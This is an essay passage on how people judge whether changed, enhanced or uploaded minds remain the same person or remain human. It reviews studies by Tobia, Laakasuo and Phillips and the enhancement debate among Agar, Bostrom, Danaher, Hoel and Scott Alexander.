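Nobody asked these relatives whether the patient was still human, and most would probably have found the question offensive. Strohminger and Nichols quote the wife of one patient with frontotemporal dementia: "It is as if a different person has crawled into [his] skin". She thought of her husband as a stranger, but still as a person.

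### Kind Phineas and cruel Phineas

Both papers open with Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage". Many philosophers have taken this to show that a large enough change makes someone seem a different person. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, noticed that Gage had changed for the worse and wondered whether people would have said the same if he had improved.

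He gave 140 people one of two stories. In one, Phineas is extremely kind before the accident and extremely cruel afterwards. In the other, the order is reversed. Participants rated whether he was the same person, from 1 (the same) to 7 (different). The average was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. Participants saw the change for the worse as a greater break, but both averages are on the "same person" side of the scale.

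In a second experiment, also with 140 people, Tobia adapted a story from Parfit. A young Russian nobleman has socialist ideals and plans to give his land to the peasants. He makes his wife promise to hold him to this even if he later changes his mind, and years later he does. In another version, he starts out wanting to keep the land and later wants to give it away. Participants again saw a greater break when he changed for the worse, by 3.63 to 2.85.

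This experiment is weaker. One question covered both whether the nobleman was a different person and whether his wife still had to keep her promise, and someone could easily think that she should keep it whoever he is. The printed statistics are also inconsistent, since a *t* value of 2.24 with 138 degrees of freedom gives a *p* value of about 0.027, not the 0.019 printed in the paper.

Tobia concludes that the direction of a change, not its size, makes someone seem different. His experiments can't show that size doesn't matter, because he varied only the direction and tried to keep the size the same. Other results suggest that a large improvement can also make someone seem different. The pill that removed psychopathy scored 74, higher than the 64 for the pill that removed empathy. *Investigating the Moral Self* also reports that moral changes in either direction disrupt identity more than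 memory loss does. So people seem to notice the size of a moral change but discount it somewhat if they like the result.

People may think that a cruel man who becomes kind has found a goodness he always had. The Psychologist reports that a reappraisal over the past decade or so credits the real Phineas Gage with an impressive recovery in his social life, so he might have benefited from the same generosity.

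In Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*, surgery turns Charlie, who has a mental disability, into a genius, and then the effect wears off. Tobia observes that readers tend to see the genius as the same Charlie but his decline as a kind of death, although Charlie ends up much as he began. Tobia adds in a footnote that the genius was crueller and more selfish than the original Charlie, which makes it less clear that the surgery had improved him.

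### Who approves of uploading

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, psychologists in Helsinki, reports four studies, including a pilot, with 952 participants in total. Participants read about a scientist who transfers his mind out of his body and judged whether this was morally acceptable. People who were familiar with science fiction approved more. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who cared a lot about moral purity, condemned it more.

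Copying a brain is not sexual, so the link between sexual disgust and condemnation of uploading needs explaining. People who score high on sexual disgust may dislike anything that interferes with the normal uses of a human body, including leaving it for a computer. They may also be more conservative in general. On either explanation, some of the condemnation probably has little to do with what the resulting mind would be like. The link with familiarity is just as ambiguous, because science fiction might make people comfortable with uploading, or people who like such ideas might read more science fiction.

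*The dark path to eternal life*, a 2021 follow-up with about a thousand participants, found that people with more Machiavellian personalities, who are more willing to manipulate others for their own ends, approved more of uploading. If they were also more willing to volunteer, the first uploads might be colder than the average person because their originals were, and people who met them might mistakenly blame the computer for that coldness.

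Approving of uploading is different from thinking that an upload is human. Someone could be sure the scientist's upload was human and still condemn him for leaving his wife with a body to bury. Someone else could think he had turned himself into a clever machine and see nothing wrong with it.

### Human in one sense and not in another

The philosopher Ben Phillips came closer to the question in *They're Not True Humans* (2022). Earlier research by Joshua Knobe and colleagues had found that people apply some words by two standards. For example, a woman who runs experiments all day but doesn't care whether the results are true is a scientist in one sense, but many people will say that in another sense she is not a true scientist.

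In four experiments, Phillips found the same pattern for "human". One standard is being a member of *Homo sapiens*, and the other is being deeply committed to doing what is right. People were willing to call someone human by the first standard but not the second, and vice versa.

This suggests that people can call a murderer inhuman without being confused about his species. Anyone writing a questionnaire about uploads would have to say which standard they meant.

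### A faster Ruth and a colder Ruth

Suppose Ruth's family meets two altered uploads of her. One is just as kind as she was but thinks a thousand times faster. The other is just as clever as she was but no longer cares much how anyone feels.

Ruth's family would probably accept the speeded-up Ruth as Ruth, and would be likely to see the speed as an improvement. When people imagined a friend they hadn't seen for 40 years and rated how much a change affected who the friend was, becoming better at multitasking scored 32 and becoming better at planning ahead scored 39, compared with 71 for becoming cruel. But nobody has asked people about anything close to a thousandfold speed-up, which is a much bigger change than becoming good at multitasking.

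Ruth's family could be sure that she was still Ruth and yet feel that she had become less human and more like a machine. Castelo and colleagues' participants likened people with enhanced minds to robots, and students who watched films of people walking rated the fastest walkers as less patient and helpful. Ruth's kindness might correct her family's impression if they had time to notice it, and she would then be as human as ever by Phillips's second standard.

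The colder upload would do worse on both questions, because it has lost the kind of trait that matters most to whether people see someone as the same person, and it has changed for the worse. If its conscience had gone completely, the family would probably be divided, as the people who read about Jim were. If it had only become brusque, most of them would probably still call it Ruth.

People would also be more willing to call a cold upload inhuman, and it would have less protection than a cold human being has. A patient with frontotemporal dementia may fail Phillips's second standard, but he plainly meets the first because he belongs to *Homo sapiens*. The upload does not, so once people decide that it is heartless, it fails both standards. They could be wrong to think it heartless, as observers often were about autistic people.

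Relatives might also disagree. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a measure of mild psychopathic traits give morality less extra weight, or no extra weight, when they judge identity. A cousin with such traits might see little difference between the cold Ruth and the old one.

### What a survey can settle

If a survey found that 80 percent of people would call the colder upload inhuman, it would measure how they use the word, not what the upload feels. They might change their minds if they learned what it feels. Similarly, a survey in 1500 would have found that hardly anyone in Europe called the Earth a planet. That would have been an accurate report of how people used "planet", even though the Earth was orbiting the Sun.

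A defender of the surveys can reply that the meanings of words, unlike the facts of astronomy, depend entirely on people's usage. To learn whether a hot dog is a sandwich, you have to find out how people use "sandwich"; studying hot dogs more closely won't help. "Human" is also an ordinary word, and a philosopher who defined it in a way that almost every competent speaker rejected would be describing some other concept.

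The reply is right that we can learn what "human" means from how people use the word, but we would still have to find out whether an upload fits that meaning. If people turn out to mean "has feelings like ours", a survey of the public can't show whether the upload has them.

How people use words is also harder to interpret than the reply suggests. Tobia presents a dilemma. If it doesn't matter to personal identity whether a change is for better or worse, then people's judgements about Gage respond to something irrelevant, and philosophers shouldn't rely on them. If it does matter, the judgements may be sound, but then whether a man is still the same person after an accident depends partly on whether it improved his character. That is hard to believe, because even if the accident made Gage cruel, he would still be his mother's son and still owe his taxes.

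People may also not mean what they say literally. Tobia compares "Gage is no longer Gage" to "I am not myself today", which nobody takes to mean that the speaker has stopped existing. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* summarises a similar criticism from 2018, in which the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued that these studies confuse being the same person with being similar. People who say "He's a different man since he stopped drinking" are praising a change in someone they still consider the same person.

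Asking people what they would do can help show what they mean. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* does this by examining what people think they owe to someone who has changed. It reports that moral character still matters to these judgments, which suggests that they depend on more than similarity. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on "human". Researchers could ask people who call the colder upload inhuman whether its owner may delete it, whether it should keep Ruth's savings, and whether her grandchildren should visit. If they thought its coldness made no difference to any of these questions, they would be using "inhuman" only to criticize its manners.

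The same choice arises for "human", but Phillips's two standards make it easier. Goodness is relevant to whether someone is humane, so a person who calls the colder upload inhuman in that sense is using the word correctly if the upload really is cold. Goodness is irrelevant to species and mostly irrelevant to having a human psychology, since cruelty is common among human beings. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the upload's coldness that it doesn't have a human mind.

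How people use the word "human" today can't settle the matter for good either, because usage can change. A child whose uploaded grandmother read her bedtime stories would learn the word partly from her. If psychologists surveyed that child at 30, she might think it obvious that her grandmother was human.

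## Would anything of value be lost? Agar on enhancement and Hoel on an inhuman future

If everybody came to use "human" as that child does, uploads would count as human without having changed. This wouldn't reassure people who worry about losing their humanity, because they expect to lose something good, and still being called human wouldn't prevent that.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that people who became vastly more capable would lose much of what makes their lives good for them. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that a future has moral worth for us only if we can recognise it as human.

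In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013), Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to about the highest level humans can now reach, but rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond it. According to Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021), Agar's benchmarks are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the long life of Jeanne Calment, who died at 122. An exact upload running at normal speed would therefore not be radically enhanced, except perhaps in its lifespan.

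### Why a better player might enjoy chess less

Agar's first argument uses the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between internal and external goods. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (Danaher, 2014) explains the distinction through chess. A good player may win prize money, which is an *external* good because it is only a result of playing well. Planning an attack and thinking carefully about the endgame are *internal* goods because they are part of playing.

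Suppose Maria plays at a chess club on Thursdays. Then a company enhances her mind with the abilities of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. She now gains the external good of winning every tournament she enters. But she loses the internal goods of making plans and being surprised by other players at the club, because a good move is as obvious to her as the answer to two plus two.

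Someone who holds what Agar calls the *objective ideal* of enhancement counts only results, and so thinks more ability is never worse than less. Someone who holds his *anthropocentric ideal* also counts internal goods and judges them by human standards, so an ability's value to its owner may rise and then fall as the ability grows. An extra 100 IQ points might improve someone's life even if an extra 500 would make it worse. Agar doesn't claim that every ability has such a peak, so he has to make the case for each one separately.

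Maria might get around the problem by switching the addition off on Thursdays. Chess players similarly leave their phones in their bags because they want to play, even though the phones can run programs that would beat any world champion. If Maria can switch the addition off, and still wants to, she keeps the internal goods and has the prize money as well. Agar's argument is much stronger if enhancement would also change what she wants.

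### Following Kasparov and following Deep Blue

Agar has a second reason to doubt that such abilities are worth wanting. He thinks we value an achievement partly because we can imagine, more or less accurately, what it would be like to do it ourselves. He calls this "veridical engagement". In *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), Danaher explains that Agar relies on simulation theory, which holds that we understand other people by running through their thoughts in our own minds.

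An amateur can read Kasparov's notes on a game and follow much of his reasoning, partly because Kasparov was once a beginner too. Nobody can do this with Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second. A person looking at one position every second, without sleeping, would need more than 1,100 years to get through the 36 billion positions it could examine in three minutes.

Speed alone wouldn't put a player out of reach in this way. If an upload of Kasparov ran a thousand times faster than a human, it would have 50 hours of its own time for a three-minute move. It would play much better than he did, but it would still think about positions the way he did, and amateurs could still follow its notes. A review of Agar's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists among his examples a mind a thousand times faster, more accurate, more insightful and more creative than ours. That mind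 is both faster and augmented, and his argument about chess applies only to the augmentation.

Even an alien style of play can interest people. In 2017 the program AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat one of the strongest existing programs. Grandmasters studied its games with delight and admired how readily it gave up pieces for a long-term attack. They could understand many of its plans even though they couldn't follow its calculations. This suggests that people need to grasp only some of what a superior mind is doing to find it interesting. It doesn't refute Agar, since he accepts that engagement comes in degrees.

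Danaher questions another of Agar's examples, a runner whose blood contains tiny machines that carry oxygen so well that she can sprint for 15 minutes. Agar expects us to care less about her races than about ordinary marathons. Danaher replies that he can imagine sprinting and can imagine running for a long time, so he has little difficulty imagining both together.

His more serious objection is that Agar describes what happens to interest people, which is a matter of psychology, when he needs to show what they have reason to value. Agar's abstract for Aarhus University's *Human Futures seminar* suggests an answer. He says that useful advice about which enhancements are good for us should reflect what human beings typically value. This seems reasonable, since there is little point in recommending mountaineering to someone who hates heights.

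But people often misjudge lives they haven't lived. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, notes that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, while most people who have become paraplegic find their lives worth living. So failing to imagine a life accurately is poor evidence that it would be a bad one. If Maria's friends can't follow her games, they lose something as spectators, but she might understand her own play perfectly well.

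### Goods that nobody has experienced yet

Most adults no longer enjoy noughts and crosses the way small children do, because they can see that every game between competent players ends in a draw. They have lost the goods internal to that game by becoming cleverer, but hardly anyone minds, because they can now play chess.

Enhanced people might find new games in the same way. Agar accepts that they might find their new abilities thrilling and discover new goods, much as we do when we grow up. But he argues that we should decide by what we value now. Danaher (2014), in *Should we bet on radical enhancement?*, sets out the choice as a decision tree. He notes that a supporter of enhancement could object that the tree leaves out new internal goods, but asks whether it isn't better to stick with what we know, since nobody knows what those goods would be.

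A little algebra shows how much depends on them. Let H be the value of the internal goods we would lose and N the value of the new ones. Let E be the value of some external good, such as a cure for cancer. Let p be the chance of getting the cure if we enhance ourselves radically, and q the chance if we don't and rely on ordinary tools instead. Radical enhancement is the better bet if

N + pE > H + qE, or N − H > (q − p)E.

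Agar thinks q is larger than p, because a separate machine is easier to build than one that has to work inside a brain. His example is a pharaoh who wants a pyramid and would do better to invest in machines that haul stone than in robotic limbs for his workers. If q is at least as large as p and N is zero, moderate enhancement is the better choice, but N is unlikely to be zero. If p and q are equal, the choice depends entirely on whether N is larger than H.

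Bostrom is optimistic about N. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and reports plains, forests and a sea beyond it. He thinks the tribe should expect to find valuable things out there, and that we should expect the same of ways of living that our present minds can't support. He also compares us to children who can't see why adults care so much about romantic love.

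The valley is a good reason to explore but a weaker reason to move permanently, since a large unknown country probably contains bad places too. Exploring would be easier for an upload than for anyone else. Maria's upload could have a copy of itself enhanced, wait a year, and ask it whether the new life was better. But the copy would judge by its new values. If it said that chess had been a waste of time, the original would learn how enhancement would change its opinion, but not whether it should want that change.

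Showing that N is larger than H might not be enough either. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* relates Agar's view to the philosopher G. A. Cohen's defence of a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. A mother wouldn't exchange her son for a slightly happier boy, even knowing that the other boy was happier. This kind of bias is hard to fault when it concerns people, but it is less convincing for pastimes, as the example of noughts and crosses shows. So Agar's case looks stronger if H consists mainly of Maria's ties to particular people rather than her Thursdays at the club.

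Bostrom doubts that enhancement would mean losing the old goods. Someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song. The same is true of many pleasures, but the point works better for music than for contests, because enjoying a game like noughts and crosses depends on not knowing how it will end.

### A future self who doesn't look back

Agar's other main argument is that radical enhancement could threaten a person's identity. He thinks this is a risk we would be wise to avoid, not a certainty. In an account of the argument written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher distinguishes two meanings of "identity". One is being literally the same person over time, and the other is whatever makes continued existence worthwhile to someone. Agar thinks his argument works for both.

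The argument begins with memory. People remember an event by rebuilding it from a sketch, using what they know and care about now, rather than by playing back a recording. In his last years, Ronald Reagan reportedly forgot that he had been president. Agar speculates that the sketches of his presidency survived, but that Reagan had lost the background knowledge he needed to fill them in.

Agar expects a radically enhanced person to have plenty of knowledge but lose interest in her past. Danaher was pleased to have cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote his post, but a much stronger future self might find the ride no more worth remembering than a walk to the shops. Agar's example is Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*. She leaves a world with roughly sixteenth-century technology, acquires superhuman strength and new senses, and gradually stops caring about who she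 used to be. Danaher points out that her home was also backward and patriarchal, so she had other reasons not to care about her past.

People sometimes treasure memories of things that have become easy. Riding a bicycle to the end of the street is trivial for an adult, but many people remember the first time they managed it because they remember how hard it was. The Notre Dame reviewer adds that enhancement might strengthen memories of the distant past. Agar's prediction could be right, but there is little evidence for it.

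Danaher compares choosing radical enhancement to starting to smoke. If a young woman who wants a long and healthy life starts smoking, she can't trust her future self to protect her interests, because that self will be addicted and will want a cigarette more than she wants to be healthy. On Agar's view, someone considering radical enhancement can't trust their future self to protect their interests either.

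Most smokers say they regret having started, so even by their own later standards they made a mistake. But an enhanced person would probably be glad she chose enhancement, so Agar has to say that her gladness shouldn't count for much with the person deciding now.

Bostrom's essay was published before either of Agar's books, but it addresses the same worry. He contrasts becoming posthuman, by which he means gaining at least one central ability far beyond the present human maximum, with turning an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs into the composer Joseph Haydn. Bloggs would have to lose all his memories, aims and skills, so he probably wouldn't survive. A person who became posthuman could keep hers. Bostrom thinks she would be most likely to remain herself if several conditions held:

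- The change adds abilities without removing old ones, and she can still use the old ones from time to time.
- It happens gradually, and she freely and competently chooses each step.
- She keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships.
- The change makes sense as part of her life story.

Moravec's woman replaced her mind with programs so that she could earn a living. She did so gradually, but she meets few of the other conditions. Maria could meet all the conditions if her addition had an off switch and she kept seeing her friends.

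Bostrom mainly compares enhancement to growing up. Adults have vastly greater mental abilities than infants, care about different things and remember nothing of their first years. If such a change destroys identity, every adult's childhood self is gone, yet we don't think it is bad for children to grow up. If it doesn't, a change of similar size in an adult need not either.

Danaher's *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014) raised a problem about Agar's use of the comparison. Agar holds that adults have an authority over the direction of their lives that children lack, and Danaher couldn't tell whether this came from adults' abilities or from their being adults. Agar replied in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014) that it comes from their rational capacities. Parents shouldn't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, because her adult self will be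 better informed and may well object. Her adult self has this authority because she is going to grow up and, like most children, wants to. An adult who doesn't expect radical enhancement owes no such deference to a cleverer being she might have become. She can ignore that being's opinion if it would think her love for her husband or for Jane Austen's novels worthless.

This is a good defence of someone who wants to stay as she is. But Agar accepts that an adult who expects to be radically enhanced should judge her present choices by what her enhanced self will know. If Maria already longs to be enhanced, his argument gives her much less reason to refuse. He could still tell her that she has misunderstood what she would lose, as he thinks most enthusiasts have.

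Danaher also asked why the change couldn't be gradual. Agar answered that gradual changes can be bad too, and gave the example of dementia. The example does show this, but dementia is bad because of what it takes away, and the dispute is about whether enhancement takes away anything comparable.

Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, suggests spreading the change over generations. Each generation would receive only a moderate enhancement, relative to a baseline measured at the age of two or later, and the next generation would start from there. Latin changed in a similar way, turning into Italian and other languages over many centuries while parents and children could always talk to each other. If Brennan's plan worked, the people at the end might be as different from us as Agar fears, but no individual would have suffered the loss of identity he describes.

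Agar concedes that nothing is "objectively inferior" about being posthuman, and that children born into a posthuman society would have lost nothing. He thinks the same of chimpanzees, and says only that, given his own values, becoming either would be bad *for him*. He also allows that people may accept great risks to avoid death, as when someone jumps from a car heading for a cliff.

### Which values are human

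Blackford thinks Agar assumes too much agreement about human values. Agar holds that members of one species can properly value things that have no value for members of another, and that humans should judge enhancement by human values. Blackford accepts that people in all societies have cared about their own security and loved their kin, but beyond such basics he finds too much variety to speak of one set of human values. Some people would give up almost anything to understand the universe better, while others would rather have a quiet life. He adds that resenting our limits may itself be typically human, and that valuing human things doesn't commit anyone to valuing *remaining* human.

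Blackford takes more seriously the problem of choosing something that will change the standards by which you judge the choice. People do this when they have a child or join the army. He borrows a distinction between aspiration and adventure from the philosopher Agnes Callard. A medical student aspires to be a doctor and has met plenty of doctors, so she has some idea of who she will become. A young American who sets off for Europe to find herself is on an adventure. Radical enhancement would be a riskier adventure, because nobody has come back to describe it. So Blackford, who is broadly in favour, recommends small steps, with time to assess the results after each.

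### Pompeii and the Shakespeare Test

Hoel might find an inhuman future horrifying even if nobody suffered a loss in reaching it. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, he proposes as a moral axiom that whether we should give a future moral worth depends on whether we find it recognisably human. He argues that as civilisations move further from us, our moral judgements about them become less certain and finally stop applying. He asks what murder could mean to a mind that can make endless copies of itself, and compares applying our ethics to such a mind with applying them to lions.

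Hoel also thinks humanness is valuable in itself. His example is Pompeii, where visitors see plaster casts of people who died sheltering their children, along with jokes on the walls and a sign warning about a dog. He believes their deaths move us because we recognise their lives, and he wants that connection to continue into the future.

Hoel admits that what counts as human is "awfully subjective", so he offers a test. A future is human if its inhabitants can still appreciate Shakespeare and his plays still reflect something of their lives. He thinks people could settle other planets or live without ageing and still pass. He expects three other futures to fail: one in which genetically designed people despise everyone else, one in which machines that feel nothing replace conscious beings, and one in which individual minds dissolve into one.

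The test may be harder to apply than he suggests. In 1966 the anthropologist Laura Bohannan described telling the story of *Hamlet* to Tiv elders in Nigeria. She had assumed it would mean the same everywhere, but the elders thought Claudius had done well to marry his brother's widow so quickly, and that the ghost must be an omen sent by a witch. They enjoyed the story but told her she had misunderstood it. Either the elders passed the test, and people can appreciate Shakespeare without understanding him as we do, or they failed, and the test excludes people who are plainly human. Non-autistic people often fail to see what autistic people feel, so a principle that ties worth to being recognised must also specify who has to do the recognising and how hard they have to try.

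History also shows that people can be very sure that something essential is about to disappear and be wrong. Agar's Notre Dame reviewer suggests that Romans may have feared the early Christians, and notes that segregationists in the American South saw racial integration as a threat to their basic values. Many of these people would have found it hard to recognise our society as a decent human one, and they would have been poor judges of its worth. Hoel can fairly reply that they all had much the same kind of brain as we do, and that he is worried about changes to minds. These examples therefore don't show that we would recognise radically altered minds.

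Hoel also says we can make no interesting moral judgements about inhuman societies, yet he calls three possible futures horrors. He could answer that he is judging the loss of our own way of life, which we understand. That would make his view consistent, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because the destruction of something good can be terrible even if what replaces it also has worth.

We can judge some things about a creature without being able to judge everything about it. We know that a lion with its leg in a trap is suffering and that this is bad for the lion, even though we can't say whether its pride is fairly governed. If an upload that shared its memories with a hundred others were in pain, we would have a reason to help it whether or not we knew what it thought about murder.

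An exact upload would pass the Shakespeare Test if it were conscious, because it would laugh and cry at the plays as the original person did. Hoel doubts that it would be conscious. He worked on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a physical system combines information and implies that a computer simulating a brain might feel nothing. He thinks an unconscious machine that praised Shakespeare would appreciate him no more than a wall with "I love Shakespeare" painted on it. If he is right, the upload fails the test because it lacks consciousness, which octopuses may well have even though they are not remotely human.

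One reader told Hoel that humanness is the first thing we should get rid of, because it includes the short-sightedness that makes a present inconvenience feel more real than a future catastrophe. The reader thought we would be more likely to survive if we edited this trait out. Most of us would probably give up short-sightedness before we gave up loving our children. This suggests that we value some human traits and merely put up with others, so a trait isn't worth keeping just because it is human.

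### What a successor would need

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander, who expected competition to strip uploaded workers of most of their inner lives, asks which features would make him willing to see artificial intelligences take over from humanity. He imagines a hopeful future in which machines and cyborgs spread through the galaxy, argue about politics, and make art that we could understand no better than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. In his bleak future, an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips. He thinks only the bleak future would be a catastrophe, although neither is human.

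He thinks it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared from the universe for ever. He would also be happier if our successors were clearly separate individuals rather than a hive mind, and he would want them to have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Any intelligent machine will probably study physics because physics is useful, but music may be a by-product of how human brains work, and a mind designed for one purpose might have no music.

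An exact upload would have all of these if it were conscious. Alexander might hesitate over whether Ruth's third upload has individuality, because it merges its memories with those of a hundred copies every night, though each copy can still carry on alone. He wouldn't need to decide whether the upload was human.

Hoel could object that we can't recognise art or curiosity in beings we don't understand. This is partly right, since we might mistake something practical for art. But a visitor who speaks no Hungarian can usually tell that a Budapest audience is enjoying a comedy. With time and some way of taking part in our successors' lives, we might be able to tell that they have art long before we understand any of it.

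Even successors with everything on his list would bother Alexander if they replaced us by force. He argues that if conscious, artistic aliens were coming to kill us and take the Earth, we would be right to fight them, however advanced they were, because they would be violating our rights to life, liberty and property. He would therefore be most willing to accept successors that didn't use force. The LessWrong thought experiment in which somebody copies everyone and then kills the originals could meet all his other conditions and fail only this one.

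### Who would bear the loss

| | What Agar fears | What Hoel fears | What Alexander fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person changed | Losing the goods of human activities and her attachment to her past | Losing her separate consciousness in a merged mind | A brain so rewritten that it is unclear in what sense it is still hers |
| People left behind | Lower moral status, and less understanding and enjoyment | Contempt from people designed to be superior | Violent replacement |
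| The world | No loss merely from being posthuman | No recognisable human life, and perhaps no consciousness | No consciousness, individuals, art or curiosity |

Agar's worries about the people left behind don't depend on what enhancement does to the enhanced. In an example from Brennan's summary, enhanced scientists have worked out how humanity came to be, and ordinary scientists accept this but can't understand the explanation. Agar thinks this would make the ordinary scientists' own work much less meaningful. He also expects ordinary people to enjoy human achievements less once they are surrounded by superhuman ones.

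Chess is evidence against that last prediction. Computers have been beating world champions since 1997, but people still play chess and follow human tournaments. Agar uses this fact to argue that we prefer human players. If we do, superhuman players shouldn't spoil our enjoyment of human ones. Science may be different, because a scientist who wants to be the first to discover something can't be if somebody else already has.

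The worry about moral status is more serious. Most people would save a human being from a burning building before a cat. Agar fears that people with moral capacities far enough above ours might have a higher status still, and that everyone, including us, would then be obliged to save them first. The Notre Dame reviewer replies that beings with better moral judgement might conclude that we have treated animals badly and take more care with us than we take with cats. This is possible, but ordinary people would be relying on the enhanced to think so. Blackford sees no duty to remain human, but thinks that enhancement shouldn't weaken the empathy that holds people together, whoever has the higher status.

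Families could lose something even if no one was cruel. Agar thinks parents may reasonably prefer human children to posthuman ones who would see them as "contemptibly primitive". Suppose Maria's enhanced upload found her old mother's conversation unbearably simple. Her mother would miss their talks even if the upload didn't. Judging the change only by the upload's happiness would leave out her mother, who had lost the most.

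### Inhuman but humane

A person could lose much of their humanness without losing empathy, though the two losses are easy to confuse. Bostrom describes someone celebrating a 170th birthday who has invented new forms of art and speaks a language that can express feelings no ordinary human has ever had. This person is also always ready to feel with people who suffer misfortune and works hard to help them recover. Much of this life is inhuman in the descriptive sense, because we couldn't recognise what was going on in it, but the person isn't at all inhuman in the evaluative sense.

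Bostrom made this character up, so the example shows only that the combination makes sense, not that enhancement would produce it. Hoel's designer people, by contrast, belong to *Homo sapiens* and could follow Shakespeare's plots if they cared to, but he expects parents to choose intelligence over empathy so often that they will be arrogant and cruel. One reader doubted this, pointing out that members of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, don't generally think everyone else is subhuman.

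Hoel might say that the 170-year-old's compassion is part of the thread he wants to keep, and that such a being is human enough. In that case, he may care most about fellow feeling, which a being could have without sharing our games, language or lifespan. Maria's mother might agree with him. She could bear not understanding Maria's chess, or most of what Maria said, if Maria still visited her and cared when she was ill.
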